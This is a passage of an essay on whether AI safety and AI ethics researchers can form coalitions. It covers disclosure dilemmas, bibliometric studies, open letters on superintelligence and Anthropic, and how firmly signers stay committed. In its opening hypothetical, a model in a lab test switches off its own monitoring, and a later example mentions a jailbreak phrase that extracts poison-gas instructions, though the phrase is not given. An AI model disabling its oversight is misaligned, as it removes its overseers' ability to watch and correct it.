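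Bob refuses because forty people whom a faulty model wrongly denied loans would fall below the limit, and he thinks they have as much right to an explanation as anyone else. Carol also refuses, but her reason is a laboratory test in which a model switched off its own monitoring. Bob doesn't mind leaving the test out because nobody was hurt, but Carol thinks it is the most important report of the year. She would happily drop the loan case, because engineers already understand that fault and have fixed it.

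They divide differently over openness. Suppose someone reports a phrase that makes a model explain how to produce a poison gas, and the company can't fix every copy because thousands of people have already downloaded the model. Alice wants to keep the report secret because publishing it would help attackers. Bob thinks the public should know about the danger, and Carol wants engineers at other companies to have the details. They can probably agree to publish a warning without the phrase and send the full report to the agency and other companies. They will find it harder to agree on whether companies should offer downloadable models at all. Alice and Carol may want companies to stop offering them, while Bob may worry more about a few companies controlling everyone's access to AI.

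Real engineers are rarely this consistent, and two people who both reason from outcomes could easily disagree about Alice's estimate. The coalition will survive if each member prefers the weakened rule to no rule. Bob might not, especially if he has come to see the loan applicants' claim as a moral matter he shouldn't compromise on.

### From courtrooms to AI policy

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed using such agreements to bring together researchers who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about its long-term dangers. They think the method suits cases where the two groups share an urgent practical problem and their underlying disagreement is unlikely to be settled soon. One example is caution about publishing research that others could misuse. Some people would support it to protect vulnerable people from criminals, and others because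 they fear the open development of very advanced AI. Their other examples include rules on military AI and measures against disinformation.

Proponents of such coalitions also cite history. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defenses largely agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those defenses. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarreled publicly in 2003 and may have lost influence as a result. These cases make the proposal plausible, but a few chosen examples can't show how often united groups succeed.

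Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement can break suddenly because its members never explored its limits, as Alice, Bob and Carol discovered. Rushing to support one policy may also cut short a conversation that would have led everyone to a better one. They consider the worst case to be an agreement on a vague principle, which hides disagreements without producing a policy. They recommend tying any agreement to a concrete, achievable measure.

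### How far safety and ethics researchers collaborate

AI safety and AI ethics researchers still mostly work apart. Roughly speaking, safety researchers study loss of control and other dangers from capable systems, while ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences, sorted researchers by the keywords in their papers, and looked at who had written with whom. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one field. A rough calculation from their figures suggests the share would have been about half if researchers had chosen coauthors without regard to field.

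The safety and ethics fields are separate, but the divide may be less severe than it sounds. Fifty-one percent of researchers with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, so many don't fit neatly into either. Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the fields depends on a handful of people, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest coauthor chains between the two fields. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53 percent, so most of this concentration seems to come from a few people having very many coauthors.

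In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined how papers treat the other field. Kasirzadeh is the philosopher who signed both the extinction statement and the FAccT statement in 2023. The researchers had a language model classify 3,555 papers and checked a sample themselves. The model's labels matched theirs only moderately at first, so the categories are rough.

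| How the paper treats the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Does not engage with it in any depth | 95.4% |
| Places its concerns alongside the paper's own | 72 papers |
| Tries to connect the two fields' problems | 59 papers |
| Attacks its approach | 32 papers |

Most of the 95.4 percent is probably harmless, since someone writing about noisy data has no particular reason to discuss the other field. Open hostility is rare in these papers, though ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational.

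About three-quarters of the 163 papers that engage more deeply discuss whether the evidence behind safety claims is good enough, making this the most common theme. The two fields overlap most directly on whose values an AI system should follow. They hardly overlap on technical protection. None of the 59 papers that connect them dealt with making models resistant to attack, compared with a fifth of the papers that ignored the other field.

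There is little sign yet that safety and ethics researchers are working together on incident reporting, although it looks like an ideal joint project. Among the connecting papers, 13 of the 38 from safety research discussed public oversight, a theme that includes auditing and incident reporting, but only one of the 21 from ethics research did. Seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers also discussed it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some ethics researchers want stronger oversight without seeing safety researchers as allies.

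The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI brings safety and ethics researchers to one conference, but Roytburg and Miller observe that even its call for papers tends to put the two subjects in separate tracks. They suggest joint tracks with mixed review panels, and shared tests that require a model both to resist misuse and to treat groups of people fairly.

### What a shared agenda can hide

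People worried about misuse and people worried about fairness can both praise a shared test in public, but whoever sets the weights decides whose concern comes first. Suppose model X scores 95 for resisting misuse and 80 for fairness, while model Y scores 85 and 95. If the two scores count equally, Y ranks higher, by 90 to 87.5. If resistance to misuse counts for 70 percent, X ranks higher, by 90.5 to 88.

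AI safety and ethics researchers compete for money and attention, and some ethics researchers think the basic problem is that a few companies hold too much power. The main objection to uniting the fields is that a joint program dependent on those companies for funding or access to models might study many kinds of harm but never ask whether the companies should be building the models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge the danger of "false consensus" and warn that people can cite the other field's concerns as cover without changing their own priorities. They accept that confrontation may sometimes work better, because cooperation could weaken meaningful regulation.

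Their study did not examine funding or lobbying, so it can't show how often this happens. Stix and Maas warn that division has risks too, because policymakers may treat a divided field as competing interest groups. Cooperating on one rule seems safer than adopting a single agenda, since ethics researchers can support an incident-reporting rule and still oppose the companies that file the reports.

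### A ban with two conditions

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The signers wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The first condition suits people who worry about outcomes or engineering standards, and the second suits people who worry about consent.

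When the Center for AI Safety described the call in its newsletter, more than 50,000 people had signed it, including religious leaders, five Nobel laureates, and political figures from the left and right. The center called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. It also reported a poll, released with the call, in which about two-thirds of American adults opposed creating superintelligence, at least until someone proves it safe and controllable.

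The call to ban superintelligence is more specific than "AI should be safe" because it names a policy. But the signers did not say what share of scientists makes a consensus, how to measure public support, or who would enforce the ban. If 80 percent of AI researchers thought superintelligence was safe, signers might disagree about whether to lift the ban.

Dean Ball objected at the time that the call lacked details and would be hard to carry out. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Ball has a point, because this coalition would probably split over the details. But nine months later he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which didn't give many details either. He may have found it easier to support vague preparations for a slowdown than a vague ban.

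### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, *The MisAnthropic Statement* brought together an even stranger group. According to the signers, Anthropic warns that self-improving AI might escape human control or put too much power in a few hands, yet "races to build it first". They accused the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while weakening its safety pledges. They concluded that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and that people must reject what they called a reckless bid for power "in the name of the greater good".

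The Center for AI Safety organized the statement and timed it for the day before Anthropic's initial public offering. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the signers "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*). They include Nate Soares, who wants to halt superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Other signers include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; Émile Torres, a fierce critic of longtermism; and Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer the AI Impacts survey because of its "AI-doomer" perspective.

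Even the moral philosophers come from different schools. Peter Railton has defended a form of consequentialism, while R. Jay Wallace bases morality on what people owe one another. When a company appeals to the greater good, a consequentialist can reject the argument because the company has miscalculated, and someone who shares Wallace's view might reject it because no calculation gives a company the right to risk other people's lives.

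The signers of the statement say Anthropic lobbied for "self-serving regulation", a phrase that people who want opposite policies can accept. The Center for AI Safety complains that the company tried to weaken AI safety bills, while an accelerationist could sign because Anthropic supports such bills at all. Both could cite Anthropic's record in California, where it asked for changes to SB 1047 and later endorsed SB 53.

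The signers don't have to settle this, because they don't ask for any particular law. "Reject" could mean refusing to buy Anthropic's shares, work there or use its products, or it could mean regulating the company more strictly. Stix and Maas warned about this sort of agreement, though it may still achieve its immediate purpose of damaging Anthropic's reputation for safety.

Anthropic has long defended itself against the charge of racing by arguing that powerful AI is probably coming anyway, so it is better to have safety-focused companies at the forefront. It can also point to its call for a coordinated way to pause and its endorsement of *Pacing the Frontier*. But that defense doesn't address the complaint about its safety pledges. According to Constantin, the center says that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

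| | October 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Superintelligence, whoever builds it | One company |
| Request | A ban until two conditions are met | To "reject" the company's attempt to gain power |
| Signers | More than 50,000 at first, later 134,015 | About 430 after a day, more than 1,000 within a week |
| What happened next | No government has adopted the ban | Anthropic sold its shares the next day |

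The early November figure comes from Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, and the later one from Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. They report that the share sale raised more than $81 billion, a record. The statement didn't stop investors, but it had been public for only a day, so we can infer little from the sale about whether the signers will act on it.

Neither total shows how many engineers signed. The website for the November statement displayed about 90 names with job titles, including several engineers but nobody who listed a current job at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. Most of these people were therefore criticizing companies they did not work for.

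### Who still acts when it costs something

A coalition's breadth is the number and variety of people who sign. Its durability is how many of them still act when they lose money, work or friends by doing so. If one in 1,000 signers of a petition would risk a job for the cause, a petition with 50,000 signers has 50 such people, fewer than the 60 in a 600-signer letter where one in ten would. The published totals don't show how many signers would take that risk.

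The 2023 extinction statement shows how little a signature can commit someone to. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists Dario Amodei and three other Anthropic leaders among the statement's signers. Three years after the statement, the Center for AI Safety, which organized it, was leading a campaign against Anthropic. Amodei can say that he still treats extinction as a global priority and is building AI to reduce the danger. The center thinks he is adding to the danger, and the statement is too general to settle their disagreement.

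Employees' behavior is better evidence, though still limited, and it suggests that far fewer people will resign than sign a letter. Nearly a third of the researchers in Zhang and colleagues' survey said they would resign, or threaten to, over lethal autonomous weapons. About a thousand Google employees reportedly signed the 2026 letter against classified military work, and at least two people at DeepMind resigned over military work that year. The survey answers and the resignations are not fully comparable, because the survey question was about weapons rather than all classified work, and other employees may have left quietly, refused assignments or joined the union campaign.

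Some people quit their jobs over existential risk. On September 9, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced in a post that they were resigning from Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*). The post attracted wide attention, and in the following days the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. One resignation can't show how many colleagues share the concern, but it is a more reliable sign of one person's commitment than a signature on a statement.

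Employers' commitments can weaken too. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their AI and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. The institute isn't a neutral judge of these companies, because it organized the October statement and its leaders signed the November one. However, Google's removal of its weapons pledge and the Pentagon contracts are public facts.

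Anthropic gave up a broad ban on military work but refused to drop its two specific limits in the Pentagon dispute, despite the cost to its business. A narrow limit may last longer because everyone can see when a company breaks it. But Anthropic's refusal is only one case, and its pledge to pause unilaterally, which was also fairly specific, did not last.
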